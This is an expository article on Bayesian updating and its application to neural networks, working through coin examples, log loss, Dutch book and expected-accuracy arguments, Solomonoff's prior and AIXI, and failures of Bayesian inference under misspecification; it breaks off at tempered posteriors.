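# Bayesian updating and Bayesian neural networks as models of learning agents

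## Bayes' rule and neural networks: the basics

In Bayesian updating, a learner gives each of several hypotheses a probability and revises those probabilities by a fixed rule as data come in. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, whose essay containing its core ideas appeared in 1763. Statisticians use it to estimate unknown quantities from samples, and philosophers treat it as a standard for rational belief. Machine-learning researchers also apply it to neural networks, the kind of program behind today's image classifiers and language models.

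A training procedure adjusts an ordinary neural network's many internal numbers until its outputs match a set of examples. Nobody lists hypotheses or assigns them probabilities, but some researchers hold that the outcome is close to what Bayes' rule would give. Judging that claim requires some vocabulary from both fields, starting with probability.

### Updating on a coin

Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a degree of belief, or credence, of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists two norms for credences that most Bayesians accept. The first is that, at any given time, a person's credences across a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true, should never be negative and should sum to 1. The second is that a person who learns something new should reduce to zero their credence in every possibility it rules out, then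 multiply the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. This preserves the ratios between the remaining credences, so if one possibility was twice as credible as another and both survive, it is still twice as credible.

Suppose a coin's chance of heads is 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, each equally likely at first, and it lands heads, heads, tails. Three kinds of coin and eight possible sequences of three tosses make 24 possibilities, and the observed sequence rules out all but three, one for each kind of coin. The probability of each remaining possibility is the starting probability of that kind of coin times its chance of landing heads, heads, tails. For the 0.75 coin, that is 1/3 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.25, or about 0.047. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum gives the updated probability of each kind of coin.

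| Chance of heads | Prior | Likelihood of heads, heads, tails | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.125 | 0.042 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.141 | 0.047 | 0.45 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.104 | 1 |

The column headings are the standard terms. The prior is the set of probabilities a learner gives the hypotheses before seeing the data, the likelihood is the probability that a hypothesis gives to the data observed, and the posterior is the set of probabilities after updating. The total in the fourth column, 0.104, is the probability of the data averaged over the prior. Statisticians call it the evidence, or the marginal likelihood. Written for any finite list of hypotheses H₁, H₂ and so on, with data D, Bayes' rule reads:

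P(Hᵢ | D) = P(D | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Hⱼ) P(Hⱼ)

The learner can also use the posterior to forecast the next toss, by averaging the chance of heads for each kind of coin, weighted by that kind's posterior probability: 0.15 × 0.25 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.75 = 0.575. The predictive distribution is therefore 0.575 for heads and 0.425 for tails, although no coin in the set has a 0.575 chance of heads. A learner who considered only the most probable kind of coin would forecast 0.75, ignoring the 55% probability that the coin is of another kind. Orloff and Bloom (2014), in the course notes *Bayesian Updating*, warn students not to confuse prior and posterior probabilities, which apply to hypotheses, with predictive probabilities, which apply to future data.

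The learner could equally have updated after each toss. The first head changes the three probabilities from a third each to 0.17, 0.33 and 0.50; the second changes them to 0.07, 0.29 and 0.64; and the tail changes them to 0.15, 0.40 and 0.45. The posterior after each toss becomes the prior for the next, as the slides of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Prediction and Odds* (2022) explain, provided the observations are independent given the hypothesis. Under that condition, the order of the tosses doesn't matter either.

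Bayes' rule does not supply the prior, and the prior matters a good deal when there is little data. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Class 13 in-class problems* (2022) use the same three kinds of coin but make the fair one twice as common as each of the others. With that prior, after heads, heads, tails, the fair coin is the most probable at 0.57, the 0.75 coin drops to second at 0.32, and the remaining coin has 0.11. The *Prediction and Odds* slides give a medical example in which the prior probability is very low. Marfan's syndrome, a disease of connective tissue, affects about 1 person in 15,000, and a certain group of eye problems is ten times as common among people who have it as among people who do not. Finding those problems in a patient multiplies the odds of the disease by ten, but the probability is still only about 1 in 1,500. A second sign, nine times as common among people with the disease,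 raises the probability to 0.6%.

### Scoring a forecast

Comparing learners requires a score for their forecasts. The usual choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and infinite if it was 0.

The Bayesian learner gave heads a probability of 0.5 before the first toss, 0.583 before the second and 0.643 before the third, which left 0.357 for the tail that came up on the third toss. The losses are 0.69, 0.54 and 1.03, which add up to 2.26. This total equals minus the logarithm of 0.104, the evidence from the table, because multiplying the probabilities the learner gave to the three outcomes gives the probability of the whole sequence. Someone who had said 0.5 every time would have lost slightly less on these tosses, 2.08, because the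 two heads had raised the learner's probability for the 0.75 coin just before the tail.

A related quantity measures what a wrong forecast costs on average. Suppose the coin is in fact the 0.75 one. A forecaster who knows this will lose 0.562 per toss on average, because the toss is uncertain even so. A forecaster who goes on saying 0.575 will lose 0.629. The difference, 0.067, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the forecast. In general, for a true distribution P and a forecast Q,

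KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₓ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes x. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q agree, so a forecaster who wants a low expected log loss can do no better than to report the true probabilities. It isn't a distance in the everyday sense, because swapping the two distributions changes the answer: if the true chance were 0.575 and the forecast 0.75, the extra loss would be 0.073.

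Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, uses this score. The model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training lowers its average log loss on the tokens that actually follow. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that companies compare their models by perplexity, the exponential of this average log loss. A perplexity of 10 corresponds to the loss of a forecaster who spreads probability evenly over ten tokens. He describes pretraining as building a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor. The two are equivalent because in coding theory an event with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record, so better forecasts produce shorter files.

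Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, adds that log loss on unseen text does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn, for example, to write code and be helpful. It therefore measures how well a base model predicts, but misses much of a finished assistant's behaviour. It is sensitive enough to track the field's progress in prediction. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models on a fixed set of the company's own code that was kept out of training. Average log loss on that set fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that.

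### Networks, weights and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit takes outputs from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, and passes the result on. The network takes numbers describing an image or a passage of text as input and produces a prediction, often as probabilities.

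*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the learning problem with mangoes. A shopper wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good, and has a record of mangoes bought earlier. Each mango is a point in a square, with colour along one side and softness along the other, and a classifier marks out the part of the square where it predicts "good". For a network of a given design, each setting of the weights fixes one such classifier, and learning means finding a good setting.

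The search uses a loss, a number that is high when the network's outputs on the examples are poor. Log loss is a common choice. The usual search method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), starts from random weights. It takes a small random batch of examples, works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss on that batch, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with new batches, often many thousands of times. The steps are noisy because each batch is only a sample of the examples.

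A model with two weights, a and b, is enough to show the procedure and a difficulty with it. For an input (x₁, x₂), it predicts ax₁ + bx₂. The only training example has input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. The loss is squared error and both weights start at zero, so the first prediction is 0 and the loss is 4. With a step size of 0.1, the first step raises both weights to 0.4 and cuts the loss to 1.44. The second step raises them to 0.64, and with further steps both approach 1, where the loss is zero.

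But a = 2, b = 0 also has zero loss, as does any other pair that sums to 2, such as a = 5, b = −3. These pairs fit the example equally well but can differ on new inputs. For (1, 0), the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0) and (5, −3) predict 1, 2 and 5. The single example restricts the two weights to a line but doesn't determine where on the line they lie. The point SGD reaches depends on where it starts. From (0, 0) it reaches (1, 1), the pair with the smallest weights, while from (2, −2) the same updates lead to (3, −1).

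Large networks often have far more weights than training examples, so many different settings of the weights can fit the data equally well. Some of these settings compute exactly the same function, such as those that differ only by swapping two units in a layer along with all their connections. Others give the same outputs on every training example but different outputs on new ones.

For this reason researchers distinguish training error from test error. Training error is the share of mistakes a network makes on the examples used to train it. Researchers want to know the chance of a mistake on a new case, but they can't calculate it without knowing the process that produces the cases. They estimate it with test error, the share of mistakes on a test set held back from training. A network generalises well when its test error is low too. Statisticians traditionally advised that a model flexible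 enough to fit its training data perfectly would probably overfit, meaning it would pick up noise and do badly on new cases.

Deep networks regularly go against that advice. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in a standard image dataset with random ones. Popular networks still reached near-zero training error, even though there was no longer any pattern to learn. On the true labels, the same networks had low training error and low test error. These networks are therefore flexible enough to memorise random labels, so limits on what they can fit cannot explain why they generalise. Something else must favour the solutions that generalise among the many that fit the training data.

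Researchers disagree about how to explain why neural networks generalise well. Wilson (2025) argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the puzzle is overstated. On this view, one can allow a very flexible set of solutions with a soft preference for the simpler ones that fit the data, and long-standing theory can describe the result. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that classical theorems link good generalisation to the simplicity of a whole class of models, and that no comparable theorem links it to the simplicity of the single model that training selects.

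### Three uses of "Bayesian"

Bayes' rule can be applied to neural networks by treating each setting of the weights as a hypothesis, like each kind of coin in the earlier example. The likelihood of a setting is the probability it gives to the training labels, and its total log loss on those labels is minus the logarithm of that likelihood. Training by log loss is thus a search for weights with a high likelihood. A prior over weights would complete the parallel, and a soft preference for simple solutions looks rather like one. "Bayesian" has three uses in this field, and whether the parallel holds for real networks depends on which is meant.

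In the first sense, Bayes' rule is a standard for an agent, human or artificial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this sense, and its two norms concern how credences *ought* to fit together and change. Someone who accepts the norms would treat a finding that people update badly as a criticism of the people rather than of the norms. Support for the standard has to come from arguments about rationality, or from proofs of what an agent gains by following it.

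The second use refers to a way of building networks. An engineer can choose a prior over the weights, compute or approximate the posterior given the training data, and average the predictions of many weight settings. The result is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. In the two-weight model, the engineer would keep the whole line of pairs that sum to 2, with some pairs more probable than others. Engineers can judge the method by how well it predicts and how much computation it needs, so someone who rejects Bayes' rule as a theory of rationality could still find it useful here.

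The third use is descriptive and applies to ordinary networks that people trained without a prior or a posterior in mind. Calling such a network Bayesian is a factual claim that measurements could show to be wrong. People use this description to make two different claims.

One claim, about training, is that if researchers train the same network many times from different random starts, the frequency of each kind of solution roughly matches its probability under a posterior over the weights. Here the hypotheses are settings of the weights, and the data are the training set.

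The other claim is about predictions within a prompt, the text that a user gives a language model. Models can adapt to examples in a prompt while their weights stay fixed, which researchers call in-context learning. Suppose a prompt describes the three kinds of coin, equally likely, and reports heads, heads, tails. If the model's predictions follow Bayes' rule, it should give heads a probability of 0.575 for the next toss, and a researcher can compare this with the probability it actually gives. Because the weights do not change, the hypotheses here are possible sources of the text, such as the three coins, and the data are the contents of the prompt. An image classifier that takes one picture at a time has no series of examples to adapt to, so only the claim about training applies to it.

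## The ideal Bayesian agent: reasons for updating and what it guarantees

As a standard for agents, Bayes' rule covers only belief, and an agent also has to act. The ideal Bayesian agent starts with a prior over environments. An environment is a rule that fixes the probability of each next observation, given everything the agent has seen and done so far. The agent observes something, updates by Bayes' rule, and takes the act with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how much it values an outcome. Then it observes the result and repeats the cycle. After a history h of acts and observations, it chooses the act a that maximises

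Σᵢ P(Hᵢ | h) U(a, Hᵢ)

where U(a, Hᵢ) is the utility it can expect from a, and from its later acts, if the environment is Hᵢ.

Suppose someone offers the agent a $55 bet that pays $100 if the next toss of one of the three coins from the earlier example is heads. After heads, heads, tails, the agent's forecast for heads is 0.575, so the bet is worth $57.50 and the agent takes it. Before any tosses, the forecast is 0.5 and the agent declines. If it could watch one toss before deciding, it would bet after a head, when the forecast is 0.583 and the expected gain is $3.33, and decline after a tail. It expects a head half the time, so watching is worth $1.67. An agent that only maximizes its expected winnings would therefore pay up to $1.67 to explore.

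Philosophers call updating on a learned proposition E conditioning, or conditionalization. One reason to condition is that it leads to better choices. Pettigrew (2019), in *What is conditionalization, and why should we do it?*, presents a theorem to this effect, which goes back to Savage, Good and Brown. Under the agent's own prior, no other plan with one fixed response to each piece of evidence is expected to lead to better decisions, and for some decisions every such plan is expected to do worse. Philosophers most often discuss two other arguments, one about sure losses and one about accuracy.

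### The Dutch book over time

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. David Lewis devised a version in which the bets are made at different times, and Paul Teller first reported it in 1973. The argument has three premises. First, an agent with credence p in a proposition regards $100 × p as a fair price at which to buy or sell a bet that pays $100 if the proposition is true, and it will accept several fair bets together. Second, the agent has settled in advance what credence it will adopt if it learns E, and the bookmaker knows this. Third, something is wrong with an agent if its credences and plan together lead it to regard as fair a set of bets that guarantee a loss.

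Take the three coins again, equally likely, with one toss to come. By Bayes' rule a head should raise the probability of the 0.75 coin from a third to 0.5, but this agent plans to raise it only to 0.4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives general formulas for the bets. In this case, the bookmaker sells the agent three bets before the toss:

- For $25, a bet that pays $100 if the toss is heads and the coin is the 0.75 one.
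- For $25, a bet that pays $50 if the toss is tails.
- For $5, a bet that pays $10 if the toss is heads.

If the toss is heads, the bookmaker buys a fourth bet from the agent for $40. The agent must then pay $100 if the coin is the 0.75 one. Each price is fair by the agent's credences at the time of the bet.

| Agent's gain or loss | Tails | Heads, 0.75 coin | Heads, another coin |
|---|---|---|---|
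| First bet | −$25 | +$75 | −$25 |
| Second bet | +$25 | −$25 | −$25 |
| Third bet | −$5 | +$5 | +$5 |
| Fourth bet | no bet | −$60 | +$40 |
| Total | −$5 | −$5 | −$5 |

The loss is the gap between the two credences (0.1) times the probability of heads (0.5) times the $100 stake. If the agent planned to adopt a credence above 0.5 instead, the bookmaker would reverse the bets. Brian Skyrms showed the converse, that an agent who plans to condition avoids such a book.

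The link between belief and betting is open to doubt. In the encyclopedia's example, a person with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but not both, since losing both would leave no bus fare. Defenders of the betting argument can state the stakes in utility instead of money. They can also treat the sure loss as a symptom of inconsistency, since the agent's present credences and its plan for updating imply different values for the same bet, even if no one offers that bet.

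In 1989, Bas van Fraassen objected to the premise about the plan. The bookmaker has to know before the toss that the agent will end up at 0.4 in order to know which way to bet. Suppose the agent has no plan, sees a head and ends up at 0.6. The fourth bet would then cost the bookmaker $60, and the agent would finish $15 ahead. So the argument counts against committing in advance to a rule other than conditioning, but not against having no rule. Van Fraassen was content with that conclusion. In *A critique of van Fraassen's voluntaristic epistemology*, Kvanvig interprets him as saying that anyone who follows a rule for revising beliefs must follow a Bayesian one, but that a rational person need not follow a rule at all. Kvanvig rejects both van Fraassen's case against non-Bayesian rules and his view that rules are optional.

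Some agents who plan their updates can avoid a Dutch book without conditioning. Pettigrew imagines a meteorologist who thinks a hurricane has hit Panama City (60%), Pensacola (20%), Mobile (15%) or Biloxi (5%), and who is about to learn whether it hit Florida, where the first two cities are. If it did, conditioning gives them 75% and 25%. Her rule instead permits either 70% and 30% or 80% and 20%. If it did not, the rule permits the same two splits between Mobile and Biloxi. The rule never permits the Bayesian answer, yet no bookmaker can be sure of a profit from her, because her prior is a weighted average of the posteriors that the rule permits. The Dutch book argument therefore supports conditioning only for agents whose plans specify a single response to each possible observation.

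### Expected accuracy

Greaves and Wallace (2006), in *Justifying conditionalisation*, argue for conditioning without appealing to bets. They prove that, under certain conditions, conditioning is the only updating plan by which an agent should expect to have the best beliefs.

The expected-accuracy argument for conditioning has three premises. The first is that a score measures accuracy, and this score must be strictly proper for conditioning to be the only rational plan. A score is strictly proper if an agent with any given set of probabilities expects those probabilities to score better than any others. Log loss qualifies, with lower loss counting as higher accuracy. The second premise is that the rational plan is the one with the highest expected accuracy under the agent's prior. The third is that the agent knows in advance a list of propositions, exactly one of which is true, and will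 learn which one.

The proof groups the possibilities by what the agent would learn in each. A plan's expected accuracy is then a sum with one term for each possible piece of evidence Eᵢ. Each term is the probability of Eᵢ times the expected accuracy, given Eᵢ, of the credences the plan prescribes for that case. This conditional expectation is calculated with the probabilities P(· | Eᵢ), and by strict propriety, the credences with the highest expected accuracy under those probabilities are the probabilities themselves. Every term is therefore highest when the plan prescribes P(· | Eᵢ), which is conditioning.

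The coins show roughly how large the effect is. Suppose the agent sees one toss, and we then score its credences about which coin it has by log loss. Its expected loss is 1.01 if it conditions on the toss and 1.10 if it ignores the toss and keeps a third on each coin. Now suppose it overreacts. After a head, it puts 0.80 on the 0.75 coin, 0.15 on the fair coin and 0.05 on the other, and it swaps the 0.80 and the 0.05 after a tail. Its expected loss is then 1.24, which is worse than if it had ignored the toss.

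The premise about evidence is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose a friend watches a coin toss and will report the result to the agent only if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the agent learns nothing, so conditioning on what it has learned leaves its beliefs unchanged, even though the lack of a report means the coin landed tails. Schoenfield (2017), in *Conditionalization Does Not (in General) Maximize Expected Accuracy*, proves that the plan that maximizes expected accuracy is, in general, to condition on the fact that one learned E, instead of on E itself. The two plans coincide when the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another, cover every case, and are sure to be true if learned. A designer can often fix the problem by describing the evidence more fully, so that "no report" counts as an observation.

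The premise about expectation also has alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes how Campbell-Moore and Salow replaced it with a theory of choice that lets an agent give special weight to risk. Under that theory, the best plan is a different updating rule.

### From the plan to the update

Both arguments assess a plan that the agent makes before the evidence arrives. An agent might plan to adopt a credence of 0.5 if it sees a head, then see one and adopt 0.4 instead. Pettigrew points out that criticising this agent requires further assumptions. The usual ones are that an agent always knows what evidence it might receive, that it must plan its response, and that it must then carry out the plan. Schoenfield is among those who deny the first, van Fraassen denies the second, and Pettigrew himself has denied the third.

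Another argument concerns dispositions, meaning how the agent is in fact set up to respond. If an agent should be disposed to condition, and every actual update expresses some disposition, then an update that departs from Bayes' rule reveals a disposition the agent should not have. Horowitz (2025), in *Plans, Learning, and Deferring*, also prefers dispositions to plans, but for a different reason. In her example, a parent is about to buy either a red or a spotted salamander and will match the choice to whatever an observer believes, tossing a coin if the observer is undecided. Credences of 50% each look rational for the observer. But a *plan* to become certain of "red" would, if carried out, make the observer perfectly accurate. Horowitz argues that people naturally judge a plan by its results when carried out, and that by this test conditioning is a bad plan, though a good disposition. In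 this example, the observer's belief changes the fact it is about. The accuracy calculation above does not account for such effects, so it does not settle how to update when forecasts influence what happens.

Other arguments address the update itself. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew considered an agent that has already learned E and is choosing its new credences. The agent uses its old credences to calculate the expected accuracy of each candidate, counting only the possibilities in which E is true, and conditioning gives the highest expected accuracy. This argument doesn't require an earlier plan, but it does require the agent to keep trusting its old credences when calculating what to expect, which an agent that has just changed its mind may see no reason to do.

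### Uncertain evidence

Conditioning requires the agent to become certain of E, and experience often falls short of that. Someone who glimpses a coin in bad light may come away 80% confident that it landed heads. Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for such cases. If experience changes the probabilities of E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, then for any proposition A

P_new(A) = Σᵢ P_old(A | Eᵢ) P_new(Eᵢ)

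In the three-coin example, the 0.75 coin has probability 0.5 given heads and 0.167 given tails. After the glimpse, its probability is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.167 ≈ 0.43. When one Eᵢ gets probability 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

Jeffrey's rule takes the 0.8 as given and doesn't specify how a glimpse should produce it. It also assumes that the glimpse leaves the probabilities given heads and given tails unchanged. The case for the rule is weaker than the case for conditioning. Brad Armendt constructed a Dutch book against agents who plan to depart from Jeffrey's rule, but van Fraassen's objection applies to that argument too. One natural accuracy argument has the agent pick, from all the credences that give heads 0.8, those with the highest expected accuracy by its prior. This argument fails because Pettigrew has proved that no strictly proper score of the usual additive kind,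 which adds up a score for each credence, makes this method yield Jeffrey's rule.

### A bound on the agent's losses

The arguments so far concern what an agent should expect based on its own beliefs, and an unreasonable prior leads to unreasonable expectations. A different result holds for any sequence of data. It compares the agent's log loss with that of each hypothesis in its prior, treating each hypothesis as a competing forecaster.

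Write wᵢ for the prior probability of Hᵢ. The agent's probability for a whole sequence x₁…xₙ is a mixture of the hypotheses' probabilities:

M(x₁…xₙ) = Σᵢ wᵢ P(x₁…xₙ | Hᵢ)

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any single term:

M(x₁…xₙ) ≥ wₖ P(x₁…xₙ | Hₖ)

Taking minus the logarithm of both sides reverses the inequality:

−log M(x₁…xₙ) ≤ −log P(x₁…xₙ | Hₖ) + log(1/wₖ)

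M is the evidence, and minus its logarithm is the agent's total log loss. So the agent's total loss exceeds that of any hypothesis in its prior by at most the logarithm of one over that hypothesis's prior probability. Forecasting theorists call this excess the regret. For heads, heads, tails, the agent lost 2.26, while a forecaster using the 0.75 coin's probabilities would have lost 1.96. The regret was 0.30, below the limit of log 3, or 1.10.

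With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. If a hypothesis has a prior of 1/1024, the agent's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's loss by at most 10 bits, however long the data. Over a million observations, that averages at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit each. The bound holds even if an opponent chooses the data to hurt the agent. But it only limits the agent's loss relative to its own hypotheses. If all of them forecast badly, the agent may do so too, which is why misspecification matters.

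If one of the hypotheses, Hₖ, is the process that produces the data, the agent's expected extra loss on each observation is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to its forecast. The expected total of these divergences can't exceed log(1/wₖ), even over an endless sequence. With a prior of 1/1024, that limit is 10 bits, so the expected divergence can exceed 0.1 bits on fewer than 100 observations. The agent's forecasts therefore approach the true probabilities, although the bound doesn't determine when the bad forecasts will occur.

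### When two agents come to agree

Two agents with different priors can both satisfy everything above and still disagree, which seems awkward for a standard of rationality. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this disagreement fades with shared evidence if the two priors assign probability zero to the same events. Each agent is then certain, under its own prior, that as both see more of the same data, the largest difference between their probabilities, over all events that depend on future observations, will shrink to zero.

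Agents that share a list of hypotheses and give each a positive prior meet the condition, however much their priors differ. An agent that starts 98% sure of the fair coin, with 1% on each of the other two, will come to agree with an agent that starts with a third on each. But an agent that gives the 0.75 coin zero probability will keep it at zero, however many heads it sees.

With infinitely many hypotheses the condition is harder to meet. Suppose one agent is certain that a coin is fair, and another spreads its prior evenly over every chance of heads between 0 and 1. The first agent gives probability one to the long-run share of heads being exactly one half, while the second gives this probability zero, since one half is a single point among infinitely many. If the coin is fair, their forecasts for the next toss will converge, but they will always disagree about the long-run share. The theorem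 also gives no rate of convergence, so two agents can't use it to work out how much shared evidence they need before their views are close.

### Solomonoff's prior and AIXI

The regret bound rewards a prior that leaves nothing out. Ray Solomonoff, in work published in 1964, took this as far as computation allows, with a prior that covers every hypothesis a computer program can express. Imagine a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and give it a program made of random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the output begins with x:

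M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum is over the programs p whose output begins with x, excluding any that only add unused bits to a shorter program, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A 10-bit program gets weight 1/1024, and each additional bit halves the weight, so the prior favours hypotheses with short descriptions.

For this prior, the regret bound limits the total loss on any sequence that a program generates to the length of that program. If a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π, Solomonoff's predictor loses a total of at most 1,000 bits on those digits, even over billions of them. It can also learn random processes if a program can calculate their probabilities. Program lengths depend on the choice of universal computer. Switching to another computer changes them by at most the length of a translator between the two. That length is fixed but can be large, and some choices of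 computer give bad universal priors.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which he introduced in 2000, puts this prior into an agent that acts. On each cycle the agent performs an act a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward r. With m as the last cycle it cares about, the act it takes on cycle k is

aₖ = arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q))

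The innermost sum, on the right, is Solomonoff's prior adapted to environments. It adds up the weights of all programs q that, given the acts a₁ to aₘ, output exactly the percepts e₁ to eₘ. The update removes programs that contradict the actual history. The bracket contains the future rewards and serves as the utility. The outer sums average over what the agent might perceive next, and the maxima between them select the best act at each step. The formula expresses the loop of prior, observation, update and choice, with every computable environment in the prior.

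A guarantee of accurate prediction doesn't guarantee high reward, because a bad action, unlike a bad forecast, can change the data the agent sees later. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors, one leading to a lifetime of high reward and the other to a lifetime of none, and can't reverse its choice. If it picks the wrong door, it may predict perfectly from then on and still receive no reward.

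No computer can calculate Solomonoff's predictions. Calculating M(x) requires identifying every program that ever prints x, and some programs run forever without printing anything more. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify the programs that never finish. A computer can run more programs for longer, adding the weight of each one that prints x, and the total will rise towards M(x), but there is no general way to tell how close the total is. A forecast is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate may move up or down at any stage.

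No predictor that a computer can run matches Solomonoff's guarantee. For any such predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing the next bit that it considers less likely. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and printing the opposite of its favoured bit, so the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor on it is finite. AIXI repeats the same sum over programs for every possible sequence of future actions and percepts, and no computer can run it.

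## Limits of the ideal: missing hypotheses, finite computation and unfalsifiable descriptions

The ideal agent is limited by the hypotheses in its prior. If none of them is the process that produces the data, the agent's model is misspecified. Misspecification weakens the expected-accuracy argument for Bayes' rule, because that argument relies on the agent's own prior, which gives the true process no probability.

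### When every hypothesis is false

A misspecified learner keeps updating, and its posterior usually narrows as data come in. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true process.

The reason lies in how the odds between two hypotheses change. If the observations x₁ to xₙ are independent given each hypothesis, then

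log [P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D)] = log [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] + Σₜ log [P(xₜ | H₁) / P(xₜ | H₂)]

The prior contributes a fixed amount to the log-odds, and each observation adds a term. If the observations come from a distribution P, the average of these terms approaches KL(P ‖ H₂) − KL(P ‖ H₁). When H₁ is closer to P, this average is positive, so the log-odds grow in proportion to the number of observations and the odds grow exponentially.

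Suppose a coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, but an agent considers only 0.25 and 0.75, which it treats as equally likely at first. The divergence from the true coin is 0.054 for the 0.75 hypothesis and 0.274 for the 0.25 hypothesis, so the log-odds in favour of 0.75 rise by 0.22 per toss on average. After 100 tosses the odds are typically billions to one. The agent then forecasts a 0.75 chance of heads for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, and further tosses will not correct the error.

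Misspecification also makes early evidence less reliable. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) illustrates this with a similar pair of coins. After 50 tosses of the 0.6 coin, there is about a 10% chance that the agent does not yet favour the better hypothesis, because heads have not outnumbered tails. If the coin's probability of heads were 0.75, that chance would be about 1 in 8,000.

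A fair coin is equally far from both hypotheses. Each head multiplies the odds of the 0.75 coin by three and each tail divides them by three, so, starting from equal odds,

log-odds = (heads − tails) × ln 3

The difference between the number of heads and tails is zero on average, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips, its standard deviation is 100. In half of all runs, the difference is at least 68 in either direction, which gives odds of more than 10³² to 1. In about 94% of runs, the agent is more than 99.9% certain of one of the two hypotheses, even though both are false and chance alone determines which one it believes.

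The agent's posterior doesn't settle down either. Heads and tails are tied about 80 times, on average, in 10,000 flips, and at each tie the posterior returns to 50% on each coin. Berk gave an example in which the posterior never converges, which cannot happen under the usual conditions when the model is correct. At a tie, the agent correctly forecasts 0.5. An agent that ignored every flip and kept its prior would therefore always forecast correctly and have a loss of 0.693 per flip, compared with about 0.83 for the Bayesian agent. Bervoets, Faure and Renou, who work in Berk's framework, also find that non-Bayesian updating may benefit a lone learner whose hypotheses are all false.

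### A failure in ordinary regression

In the coin example, the agent has no good hypothesis to find. Even when the list includes a good but imperfect hypothesis, Bayes' rule can fail to find it at realistic sample sizes, as Grünwald and van Ommen showed in a simple problem. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior gathers near the closest hypotheses as data accumulate, even in very large sets, under conditions on the complexity of the set and on how much prior probability lies near the best hypotheses.

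The learner must predict a number y from a number x between −1 and 1. For each example, the experimenters toss a fair coin. On heads, they pick x at random and set y to noise around zero. On tails, they set both x and y to zero. The right curve is therefore the flat line y = 0. The learner considers polynomials of every degree from 0 to 50 and assumes that the noise has the same variance at every x. That assumption is false, since half the examples have no noise, but the flat line is among the hypotheses and has substantial prior probability. With a suitable noise variance, it is also the closest hypothesis to the truth in Kullback-Leibler divergence.

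After 100 examples, the posterior's average curve still bends well away from zero, and the posterior has moved towards polynomials of high degree. In the main experiments, the learner instead had up to 50 separate inputs, of which only four mattered. Over the first 100 examples, its squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. It eventually recovered, but took longer with 100 inputs. When the noise was uniform, so that the model was correct, Bayes' rule did very well with either 50 or 100 inputs.

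The noiseless examples cause the problem, even though they lie exactly on the right curve. A curve that bends towards the noisy points lets the learner assume less noise everywhere, which greatly reduces log loss at the many noiseless points. The posterior averages many such curves, so the predictive distribution is narrow at x = 0 and wider elsewhere, a shape that no single hypothesis has.

In the published version of the paper, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) use the term hypercompression for this effect, in which the posterior's average has a lower log loss than the hypotheses that make it up. In one run, the average even beat the best single hypothesis over roughly the first 100 examples. A Bayesian who trusted the model would have assigned a probability below e⁻³⁰ to a lead as large as the one at 90 examples. The regret bound holds throughout, and someone who only wants a low log loss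 has no reason to abandon Bayes' rule here. But the individual curves are poor, and the squared error is high. A low log loss guarantees a low squared error for any one of these hypotheses, but not for a mixture of them.

### Tempered posteriors

The repair that Grünwald and van Ommen tested gives the data less influence. A tempered posterior is a posterior flattened or sharpened by raising it, or its likelihood, to a power. With the power η on the likelihood, Bayes' rule becomes

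P_η(Hᵢ | D) = P(D | Hᵢ)^η P(Hᵢ) / Σⱼ P(D | Hⱼ)^η P(Hⱼ)

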